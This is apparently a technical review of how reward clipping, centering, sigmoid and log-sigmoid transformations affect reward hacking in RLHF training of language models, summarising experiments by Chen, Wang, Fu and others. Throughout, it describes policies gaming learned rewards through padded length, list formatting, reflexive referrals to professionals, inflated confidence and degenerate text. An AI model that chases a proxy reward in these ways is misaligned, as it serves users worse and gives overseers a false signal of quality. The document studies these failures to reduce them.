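# Reward clipping compared with centered, sigmoid and preference-based rewards in language-model reinforcement learning: what the 2024–2025 experiments show about reward hacking

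## Learned rewards, the ways of reshaping them, and the signs of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model (called the policy at this stage) towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the real goal, answer quality, which nobody can measure easily enough to train on. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while answer quality stalls or falls. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching text, explains that such a run usually looks healthy because the training reward climbs, while evaluations on other tasks peak and then decline.

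Developers can fight reward hacking with a better reward model, with several reward models at once, or by stopping training early. A simpler defence keeps the same reward model but changes its scores before they are used in training. Clipping cuts off extreme scores. Centering subtracts the score of a reference response, which the starting model gives to the same prompt. A bounded curve such as the sigmoid squeezes all scores into a fixed range. Each change takes a line or two of code. In 2024 and 2025, several groups tested these changes against each other or against the raw score, on models of roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, and reached different conclusions, particularly about clipping.

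### From comparisons to a score

The training data for a reward model consist of a prompt *x*, a response that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response *y*. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

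P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

σ is the sigmoid function, which equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.88 when the first is 2 points higher and 0.98 when it is 4 points higher. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the raw score carries an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a score of 6 may mark an excellent answer to one question and a mediocre answer to another.

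The loss also flattens as the lead z grows. Its slope with respect to z has size 1 − σ(z), which is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.0009 at z = 7. Once the network ranks a pair correctly by a wide lead, that pair has almost no further influence on the lead's size. The ranking itself is not very accurate either. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from a 2-billion-parameter base and got about 70% accuracy on held-out pairs.

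### PPO, the critic and the KL penalty

Much of this work uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, which developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. It generates a response token by token, and the reward model gives the finished text a single score. PPO must then estimate how much each of perhaps several hundred tokens contributed to that score.

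It does so with a critic, a network that trains beside the policy and predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. Write V(sₜ) for that prediction after t tokens and rₜ for the reward at token t. The quantity

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

is positive when the token left the response better placed than the critic had predicted (γ is a discount on later rewards, often just 1). PPO adds up these differences over the rest of the response with shrinking weights. The sum is the token's advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantage more probable.

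The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is part of rₜ. For each token, Fu and colleagues subtract η times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and they add the reward model's score only at the last token. With η = 0.005, the penalty for a token that has become ten times more likely than under the starting model is about 0.012. The total penalty per response averages η times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

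The critic is trained by regression to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that followed, so the size of the rewards matters. An error of 7 points adds 49 to the loss, while an error of 0.5 adds only 0.25. Fu and colleagues hypothesise that very large rewards make the critic hard to fit, which makes the advantages erratic and leads to overly aggressive policy updates. If they are right, bounding the reward would help even with a flawless reward model, because it would steady the critic, and an algorithm without a critic, such as GRPO, would have less need for a bound.

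### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes two reasons to distrust a high score. The first applies when the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, because selecting for a high proxy then partly selects for high noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances, so half the gain is real when the variances are equal. This effect makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make quality fall.

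Yet quality did fall in their experiments, and they attribute most of the decline to the second reason. As training proceeds, the policy's responses become less like the text the reward model was trained on, and the link between score and quality weakens. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, even when more text no longer helps.

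Such errors appear before any reinforcement learning. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) looked at test pairs on which their reward models disagreed most with the human labels. In one pair, the user had asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. Humans preferred the response that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to the one that described kleicha as a kind of porridge and offered an article. In the Chinese data, the responses that the reward model scored too highly tended to be longer and to contain invented facts.

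Fu and colleagues compared the preference implied by their reward model, σ(score − reference score), with the judgments of a separate model. The two agreed at first but diverged once the implied preference passed 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference response's. In the same experiments, reward hacking began under several methods when the proxy reward reached about 6, but that threshold applies only to that reward model because the scale is arbitrary. High scores occurred mostly late in training, after the policy had drifted, so the comparison can't show whether the high scores or the stage of training caused the divergence.

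### Where clipping came from, and the formulas

Reward clipping began in video-game research as a way to handle differences in score size, not to prevent reward hacking. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses one network design and one set of training settings for seven Atari games whose scores differ greatly in size. It changes every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that one learning rate suits all the games, and acknowledges that the agent can then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. For example, rewards of 1 and 1000 become identical, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports an alternative for games, an adaptive normalisation that did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. RLHF code kept a looser form of clipping,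 which allows a wider range and leaves values within it unchanged. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites as precedents the Atari work and the RLHF code of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library. The library's *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) system replicates the training pipeline of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

Reward clipping, which acts on the score before PPO computes any advantage, is sometimes confused with PPO's ratio clipping, which acts on a token's probability. With the common ratio-clipping setting of 0.2, if a token had probability 0.10 before an update, raising it past 0.12 during that update doesn't increase PPO's objective any further. This slows changes to the policy, but the policy can still change a lot over thousands of updates.

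In the formulas below, r is the raw score, r₀ is the score of the reference response, and μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent scores. The function clip(r, a, b) raises r to a if it is below a and lowers it to b if it is above b.

| Transformation | Reward that training uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | r | none |
| Mean–standard-deviation | (r − μ)/s | none |
| Min–max | (r − min)/(max − min), from running extremes | 0 and 1 |
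| Fixed clip | clip(r, −c, c) | −c and c |
| Reward ceiling | min(r, c) | c above, none below |
| Running clip | clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | both move with the scores |
| Centered | r − r₀ | none |
| Centered sigmoid (PAR) | σ(r − r₀) | 0 and 1 |
| Log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) | log σ(r − r₀) | 0 above, none below |

Fu and colleagues call the centered sigmoid Preference As Reward (PAR). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it equals the reward model's probability that the response beats the reference. They average it over ten reference responses by default. Wang and colleagues, who introduced LSC, set r₀ higher when they trained for helpfulness. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set r₀ to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the responses' scores.

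The running clip trims outliers within a stretch of training but puts no lasting ceiling on the reward, because its window follows the recent scores. If the policy's scores rise by ten points, the window rises with them. Min–max shifts in a related way, since each new highest score redefines what counts as 1.

In this example, five responses to one prompt have raw scores of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the reference score is 2. The fixed clip and the ceiling are both 5, the running mean is 4, the running deviation is 2, and the running minimum and maximum are 1 and 9.

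| Transformation | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 | Score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean–standard-deviation | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Min–max | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Fixed clip at 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward ceiling at 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Running clip | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Centered | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Centered sigmoid (PAR) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
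| LSC | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.001 |

The fixed clip and the ceiling coincide here because they differ only for scores below −5.

### What reshaping can change

None of the functions in the table decreases as the raw score rises, so none can reverse the reward model's ranking of two responses to the same prompt. If the reward model gives polished nonsense a 9 and a sound answer a 4, no function in the table will score the sound answer higher. Clipping can at best make the two scores equal, and only when both lie beyond the same end of the range. Ranking the sound answer higher requires repairing the reward model or adding other information.

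Reshaping does change how much a further gain in score adds to the reward. Suppose a score rises from 6 to 9 and the KL penalty is η = 0.005. With raw scores, the reward rises by 3 points, enough to offset the penalty on 600 units of log-probability drift. Spread over a 300-token response, that drift would make every token about seven times as likely as it was under the starting model. With the centered sigmoid, the reward rises by 0.017, which offsets 3.4 units of drift, or roughly a 1% rise in probability per token. With the fixed clip, the reward doesn't rise at all, so only the KL penalty separates the two responses, and it favours whichever was more likely under the starting model.

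Wang and colleagues use the exact form of the policy that maximises expected reward u minus a KL penalty of weight γ. This policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(u/γ). If γ = 1 and two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, raw scores multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while LSC multiplies it by 1.01. If the reference was already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart.

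In the same solution, subtracting r₀ without applying a bound multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by one common factor. That factor cancels, so centering alone leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Any benefit must come from imperfect training, for instance because the critic no longer needs to predict each prompt's offset. Rescaling does change the ideal policy, and dividing scores by a deviation of 2 has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. The centered sigmoid also strengthens the effective penalty. Its slope is at most one quarter, so each point by which a score exceeds r₀ allows at most a quarter of the drift that it would with raw scores. An experiment that gives all methods the same KL coefficient therefore tests the bound and a stronger effective penalty together.

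Gains on different prompts also compete, because the same parameters produce every response. With raw scores, a step from 6 to 9 on one prompt counts three times as much as a step from 1 to 2 on another. Under the centered sigmoid, the step from 1 to 2 counts more than 13 times as much as the step from 6 to 9, and under LSC about 36 times as much. The two curves differ for very poor responses. LSC is nearly a straight line far below the reference, so improving a very poor response raises the reward by almost the full gain in score. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so the same improvement adds almost nothing to the reward.

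Compressing rewards can reverse the ranking of two policies, even though it never reverses the ranking of two responses. Suppose one policy always produces a response that scores 4, and another produces responses that score 1 and 9 equally often. The second policy has the higher average raw score, 5 to 4. The first has the higher average under the centered sigmoid, 0.88 to 0.63, and under the fixed clip, 4 to 3. Whether this reversal is an improvement depends on whether the 9 reflects real quality. Tying a 6 with a 9 does no harm if the extra three points were an artefact of the reward model, but it discards useful information if they weren't. The running clip in the table also ties the 1 and the 2, which removes any incentive to improve the worst response to the level of the second worst.

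### Telling improvement from hacking

Training is designed to raise the proxy reward, so a higher proxy reward is weak evidence of better quality. Experimenters need a second measure that training does not optimize.

The cleanest is a gold reward, and the standard design goes back to Gao and colleagues. They let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

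gold reward = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a gentler decline. In one finding the KL penalty came off poorly: in their setting the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. The design also has a blind spot that they acknowledge, because a gold model cannot reveal where the labels themselves depart from what people want.

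Their models were from the GPT-3 generation, but researchers still use the design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Under that law, ten times as much preference data raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units. They optimised by picking the best of several samples and by reweighting the starting model's outputs, without PPO, so their results don't apply to problems with the critic.

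A judge win rate is easier to obtain. A separate language model compares the trained policy's response with the starting model's on each test prompt, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy wins. Judges can favour whichever response they read first, so Fu and colleagues had their judge, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair in both orders and added up the points, counting ties as half. They capped the test set at 256 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about three percentage points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference. Chen and colleagues instead report a "win score", which is 50 plus 100 times the difference between wins and losses as a share of prompts. On 100 prompts, a policy with 60 wins and 40 losses has a win rate of 60% and a win score of 70.

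The judge is also a proxy, and like the reward model, it tends to overrate long answers. A length-controlled win rate adjusts the judge's verdicts for the estimated influence of length. Chen and colleagues call verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice, and they compare methods only at similar average lengths so that a policy can't win by writing more. Some questions need longer answers, so length alone doesn't prove hacking, but it is a bad sign when the proxy reward and response length rise while the win rate stays flat.

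In the most severe cases, the policy collapses and ends training far worse than it began. Zheng and colleagues saw policies settle into fixed patterns that earned high rewards they didn't deserve, while the training loss converged smoothly and showed no sign of the problem. The responses became uniformly longer, and their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, dropped. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a policy trained on raw scores was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, and replied with an instruction to "fuse captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". Hacked responses can also look far more ordinary. When a policy they had trained the same way on another dataset was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, its reply opened with fluent praise of Caribbean beaches,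 snorkelling and resorts, and no prices.

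## A sweep of clipping thresholds against response length (Chen and colleagues, February 2024)

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of reward hacking, in which a model writes longer answers that are no better. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model many times, varying reward clipping along with the other reinforcement-learning settings, and compared the results at equal response length. Clipping helped when they chose the threshold well, but it did not remove the reward model's bias towards long answers. They recommended a reward model trained to separate length from quality, which they called ODIN.

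### The training runs

The policy and the reward model both started as copies of Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2 7B. The preference data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote and annotated. Where annotators had ranked several responses to one prompt, the researchers used every possible pair. After discarding non-English text, they had 22,065 pairs for training the reward model and 7,494 prompts for reinforcement learning.

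Chen and colleagues used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. A PPO run made three passes over the prompts (702 updates) and took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs. ReMax is simpler and has no critic. It takes the score of a sampled response and subtracts the score of the response the current policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token. This resembles centering, but the reference comes from the current policy, so it changes during training.

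The fixed clip at c applied only to the reward model's score, so the KL penalty could keep growing after the score had reached c. *ODIN* lists these PPO settings and reports how each behaved:

| PPO setting | Values tried | Without reward clipping | With reward clipping in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping threshold c | none, 2, 4 | – | A well-chosen c raises the win score near the starting length |
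| KL coefficient η | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | Larger values limit length but lower the win score | Little effect near the starting length |
| PPO ratio limit | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Smaller is better, by about 2.5 points | 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2 |
| Responses collected per round | 32, 64, 256 | Larger is no better | Larger is no better |
| Learning rate | 5e-7, 1e-6, 2e-6 | Varied throughout | Varied throughout |

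These values make 324 combinations, though the researchers did not finish all the runs at the weakest KL penalty. For ReMax, they tried clipping thresholds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 as well as no clipping, and otherwise varied only the KL coefficient and the learning rate.

### Comparing scores at equal length

GPT-4 judged the policies on 300 open-ended prompts from the test set of LIMA, an instruction-following dataset. For each prompt, it rated the trained policy's response and Vicuna's from 1 to 10, once in each order. A response won if it scored higher in both orders, or higher in one and tied in the other. The win score, 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/n for n prompts, runs from −50 to 150, so differences are twice as large as in a win rate.

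Response length can distort this score. If a clipped run scores 65 with responses averaging 260 tokens and an unclipped run scores 60 at 220 tokens, the five extra points may come entirely from the judge's bias toward longer responses. Length would not explain the gap if both runs averaged 220 tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted each checkpoint's win score against its average response length and compared the methods' Pareto fronts. A checkpoint is on its method's Pareto front if no other checkpoint of that method scores higher without producing longer responses. Vicuna's responses averaged 220 tokens.

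This protocol is much fairer than comparing one run of each method at whatever length it reached. But a front shows what a method can do after heavy tuning. It leaves out runs that hacked badly, so a threshold that works once in twenty runs can look as good as one that works every time. Someone who can do only one run would also want to know the failure rate, which the fronts don't show.

Chance also affects the win scores. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a single score is roughly 5 points, or a little more if there are few ties. Using the same prompts for every policy removes some of that noise from comparisons. But a front keeps only the highest scores, so it favors lucky runs, and a method with more runs has more chances to get one.

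To limit the amount of judging, the researchers prioritised three checkpoints from each run: step 500, the last step, and the one with the highest reward on the evaluation set. That reward is the proxy reward, so selecting by it can favour a heavily hacked checkpoint, and a policy that was at its best at step 200 may never have been judged.

Chen and colleagues also had no gold reward, because they wanted a protocol that would work for reward models trained on real human preferences. The drawback is that they had to use response length to measure hacking and rely mainly on GPT-4 to measure quality.

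### What the threshold changed

With PPO, a suitable clipping threshold c produced a higher win score than no clipping at lengths close to Vicuna's 220 tokens. Chen and colleagues plot this gain but don't give a number for it in the text. The comparison is reasonably balanced because the grid uses the same settings for each threshold, but it covers only two thresholds and does not establish a gain at much greater lengths.

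ReMax also improved with a suitable threshold, but clipping at c = 1 hindered learning because the policy could no longer gain from higher-scoring responses. Suppose a sampled response scores 3 and the current policy's most-probable-token response scores 2. Without clipping, or with c = 4, the ReMax update uses the difference of 1 to push the policy towards the sampled response. With c = 1, both scores become 1, so the difference disappears and only the KL terms can still move the policy. If most responses already score above 1, the policy has almost nothing left to learn from. The value 1 is specific to this reward model's scale.

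Clipping also changed the effect of the KL penalty. In unclipped PPO runs, a larger coefficient kept responses from growing but held the policy near Vicuna and lowered its win score. When the sweep included clipping, the choice of coefficient made little difference near the starting length, and Chen and colleagues call the improvement at large coefficients surprising. One plausible reason is that a clipped score stops rewarding further drift once it reaches c, so the strength of the penalty matters less. But part of the effect may be an artefact of the design, because the plot that includes clipping pools three threshold settings for each KL coefficient, while the unclipped plot has only one. Each front in the pooled plot therefore draws on about three times as many runs, which would raise it somewhat even if clipping had no effect.

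The results for PPO's ratio limit are harder to interpret. Without reward clipping, tightening the limit improved the front by around 2.5 points. When the sweep included reward clipping, the tightest and loosest limits both did better than the middle one. This pattern could come from a real interaction between the two kinds of clipping or from noise. In a third of the grid, PPO collects only 32 responses per round and uses each batch once. The old and new probabilities are then identical at the time of the update, so the limit has no effect and these runs give no information about it. Another reason for doubt is that in the RLHF experiments in *Back to Basics* (2024), the limit took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved performance if it changed anything.

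Chen and colleagues conclude that reward clipping needs careful tuning and note that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* had recommended the same. They found no simple rule in their results for setting c together with everything else.

### Why the length bias survived clipping

The reward model's errors explain why no threshold could fix the problem. On held-out OpenAssistant pairs, it picked the response people preferred 86.8% of the time when that response was longer, but only 39.3% of the time, worse than chance, when it was shorter.

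This doesn't show in its overall accuracy of 70.1%, because the preferred response was longer in 66% of the test pairs. Always picking the longer response would have scored about 66%. *ODIN* reports a correlation of 0.451 between this reward model's scores and response length, so a linear fit on length alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in reward.

Clipping can't reverse the ranking when a reward model scores a padded answer above a short, accurate one. With c = 4, training still favours a padded answer that scores 2.5 over a short, accurate one that scores 1.5. If the policy keeps padding until its answers score 4, clipping removes the reward for padding further, but by then the answers are already long. A lower threshold stops the growth earlier, but it also stops the policy from learning real improvements that score above the threshold. The best c is a compromise between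 limiting padding and allowing real improvements, which fits the finding that clipping helped at moderate thresholds and did harm at c = 1.

A constant threshold c also corresponds to different levels of quality on different prompts, because the raw score includes an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Nearly every response to one prompt may score above c, so the policy learns almost nothing from it, while the responses to another may all score far below c, so clipping does not reduce the length bias.

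### Penalising length, or removing it from the reward

A length penalty acts on the bias directly. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had found that PPO markedly lengthened responses in all their settings and that reward rose with length. They tried a penalty that was proportional to length and scaled by the standard deviation of the reward. Chen and colleagues simplified it to

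r − αL

where L is the number of tokens and α is a constant to tune. At α = 0.001, the largest value they tried, 100 extra tokens cost 0.1 points of reward. Unlike clipping, this can reverse a ranking when two scores are close and one response is much longer. It improved the front under both PPO and ReMax. The researchers did not plot clipping against the length penalty under matched conditions, so their results don't say which of the two works better.

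Their preferred remedy changes the reward model itself. The final layer outputs two numbers, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and training fits the sum of the two to the human preferences. An extra loss,

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation within a batch, pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. Another loss makes the weights of the two outputs orthogonal, so that they read different features from the network below. A quality output with all-zero weights would minimise both extra losses, and the researchers normalise the weights to rule that out. Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q and discards r_L.

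Chen and colleagues compared the reward models on the held-out pairs:

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Two outputs, length loss only | Two outputs, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the preferred response is longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the preferred response is shorter | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

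The correlation with length almost vanished, while accuracy fell by about one point. But as the last row shows, even the final version was wrong on more than half of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so removing the overall correlation did not make the reward model good at recognising when a shorter answer was better.

Policies trained on r_Q nevertheless had fronts above those of the ordinary reward model at every average length of 210 tokens or more, under both algorithms. The ordinary reward model had the larger tuning budget, because its fronts pooled runs with clipping and runs with length penalties. This is good evidence that repairing the reward worked better than clipping it or penalizing length in this setting, though the pooled fronts don't show how far clipping alone fell short. In one example, a user asked what a LaTeX command for table cells does. A ReMax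 policy trained on the ordinary reward model wrote 285 tokens and wrongly claimed that the command centres a row horizontally. The policy trained on r_Q wrote 96 tokens and correctly described a cell spanning several lines.

Eight college students also rated responses, independently of GPT-4. Each comparison used 60 LIMA prompts and policies matched for average length, between 230 and 260 tokens. The students preferred the r_Q policies in every comparison, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. However, these comparisons were against policies trained with a length penalty, so the study did not measure human preferences about clipping. ODIN's reward model also did much worse in a later PPO experiment by Fu and colleagues, where the policy trained on it ended with a win rate of 0%.

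### Hacking by other means

Chen and colleagues' policies mostly produced responses of 190 to 280 tokens, and their PPO runs capped responses at 512. Responses from more recent models can grow much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A threshold that helps near 220 tokens has not been tested on that much growth. The near-zero correlation between r_Q and length may not transfer either, since it was measured on the dataset that supplied the training pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.533 for an ordinary reward model on a separate benchmark, and still found 0.468 for the best of the debiased models it compared.

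Using length as the measure of hacking also leaves other forms unmeasured. A policy that can no longer gain by writing more may learn to do something else that the reward model overrates. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a length penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a team that checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed both changes.

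Their penalty subtracted up to 0.08 points per token, 80 times Chen and colleagues' largest α, but the two reward models have different scales, so the result doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' policies suffered the same harm. Chen and colleagues' own benchmark scores show no sign of that harm. The r_Q policies scored about two points above Vicuna on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and about the same as Vicuna on three tests of reasoning and knowledge. However, Chen and colleagues ran these tests on policies trained with r_Q and with the ordinary reward model, and reported no separate results for clipped runs. They also did not measure expressed confidence.

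## Centering on a reference response, with and without a bound (Wang and colleagues; Shen and colleagues, 2024)

Chen and colleagues clipped scores at the same constant for every prompt, while Wang and colleagues set a separate limit for each prompt. Their log-sigmoid-centered reward (LSC) subtracts a reference score from the raw score and then flattens scores above the reference. LSC beat the raw score in their experiments, but neither the subtraction nor the flattening helped on its own. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used only the subtraction and still reported gains over ordinary PPO.

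### Deriving LSC from a definition of "good"

Wang and colleagues start from the policy they want training to produce. Suppose every response y to a prompt x is either good (G = 1) or not. The desired policy gives the responses that the starting model π₀ would give, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(G = 1 | x, y)

In principle, one could sample from this distribution without reinforcement learning by drawing responses from the starting model and keeping each with probability P(G = 1 | x, y). Raising that probability to the power 1/γ makes the selection stricter when γ is small.

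The ideal policy for a reward u and a KL penalty of weight γ is, as before, proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u/γ), so the two policies match if u = log P(G = 1 | x, y). All that remains is to define "good", and the researchers call a response good if it would beat a reference response with score r₀. The Bradley–Terry formula puts that probability at σ(r − r₀), so

u = log σ(r − r₀)

Each prompt's arbitrary reward offset cancels in r − r₀ but remains in log σ(r), so the derivation needs both the centering and the log-sigmoid.

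The argument for this u assumes that the goal is to beat a reference response, so a developer who wants the best possible answer has no reason to accept it. The argument also assumes that the reward model's probabilities are accurate, but Fu and colleagues found that they stop matching a judge's verdicts above about 0.8.

The slope of LSC is 1 − σ(r − r₀), which gives these values:

| Lead over the reference, r − r₀ | Probability of beating it | LSC reward | Slope of LSC | Slope of the centered sigmoid |
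|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −6.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

LSC is always within 0.69 of the smaller of r − r₀ and 0, so it behaves like a smoothed cap on the reward at each prompt's reference score.

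If the reference r₀ is too low, the reward flattens while the answers are still mediocre. If it is too high, every response lies on the straight part of the curve and LSC does little more than subtract a constant. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r₀ at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, so most of its responses begin below the reference, where the slope is at least one half. To avoid sampling 64 responses for every new prompt, they trained one model to predict the mean of a prompt's scores and another to predict the standard deviation, then calculated the percentile by treating the scores as normally distributed. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference.

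### Raw scores against LSC at equal KL distance

The researchers used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, in which each example is a conversation with two candidate final replies and a human choice between them. The helpfulness set had about 44,000 examples and the harmlessness set about 42,000. Half of each set was used to train a reward model and the other half for PPO. Each reward model was a fine-tuned T5-base with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data.

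Wang and colleagues ran PPO for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence in every case. They tested each reward with eight KL coefficients for helpfulness and six for harmlessness. They gave LSC smaller coefficients, from about 0.02 to 0.14 for helpfulness against 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores, and compared policies at equal KL distance. This is an important strength of the design, because a stronger effective penalty alone can't explain LSC's advantage.

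The two rewards differ far more at these small coefficients than in the earlier example with γ = 1. The same two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With LSC at its lowest coefficient, the ideal policy multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 1.6. With raw scores at their lowest coefficient, the ideal policy multiplies it by more than 200 billion. PPO doesn't reach that ideal, but raw scores push it in that direction.

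The researchers used two evaluators. The first was a reward model built on the much larger T5-XXL, which served as a gold reward because PPO never trained against it. A response won on helpfulness if its T5-XXL score exceeded the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, and on harmlessness if it exceeded the 95th. The second evaluator was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared each response with a random one from the starting model. It made the comparison eight times in each order, and a majority vote decided the winner.

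LSC had a higher win rate than raw scores at every KL distance, under both evaluators and on both tasks. Wang and colleagues show this only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state exactly.

The T5-XXL measure probably favours LSC on helpfulness. LSC mainly rewards reaching the 85th percentile, which is also the threshold for a win, while raw scores keep rewarding progress far beyond it. This probably doesn't fully explain LSC's advantage, since the researchers report consistent results at other percentiles and the PaLM 2 evaluation had no such threshold. A more serious weakness is that T5-XXL was trained on the same human choices as the small reward models, so it shares any bias in those choices.

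### Evidence on learned shortcuts

The clearest signs of reward hacking in these experiments appeared in policies trained on raw scores. Those trained for helpfulness tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness often told the user to see a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer, whatever the question. LSC substantially reduced both habits.

The way Wang and colleagues found the second habit weakens this result somewhat. They ran a topic model on the responses of a raw-score policy at a KL distance of about 14 and picked out the profession words in the dominant topic. They then counted how many responses from each method contained those words. This procedure is good at finding the habits of raw-score policies, but it would miss a shortcut that only LSC policies learned.

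They also compared the distributions of proxy rewards at matched KL distances, about 18 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. LSC produced fewer very low and very high scores. The drop in very high scores is weak evidence of less hacking, since LSC hardly rewards such scores, deserved or not. They got better evidence by grouping the responses by proxy reward and looking at their T5-XXL scores. The proxy overstated quality less under LSC, most clearly among the highest-scoring responses.

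### Centering alone and the curve alone

Wang and colleagues also tested centering and the log-sigmoid separately on the helpfulness task. Centering alone performed the same as raw scores, which fits the theoretical result that centering leaves the ideal policy unchanged. The log-sigmoid alone performed worse than raw scores.

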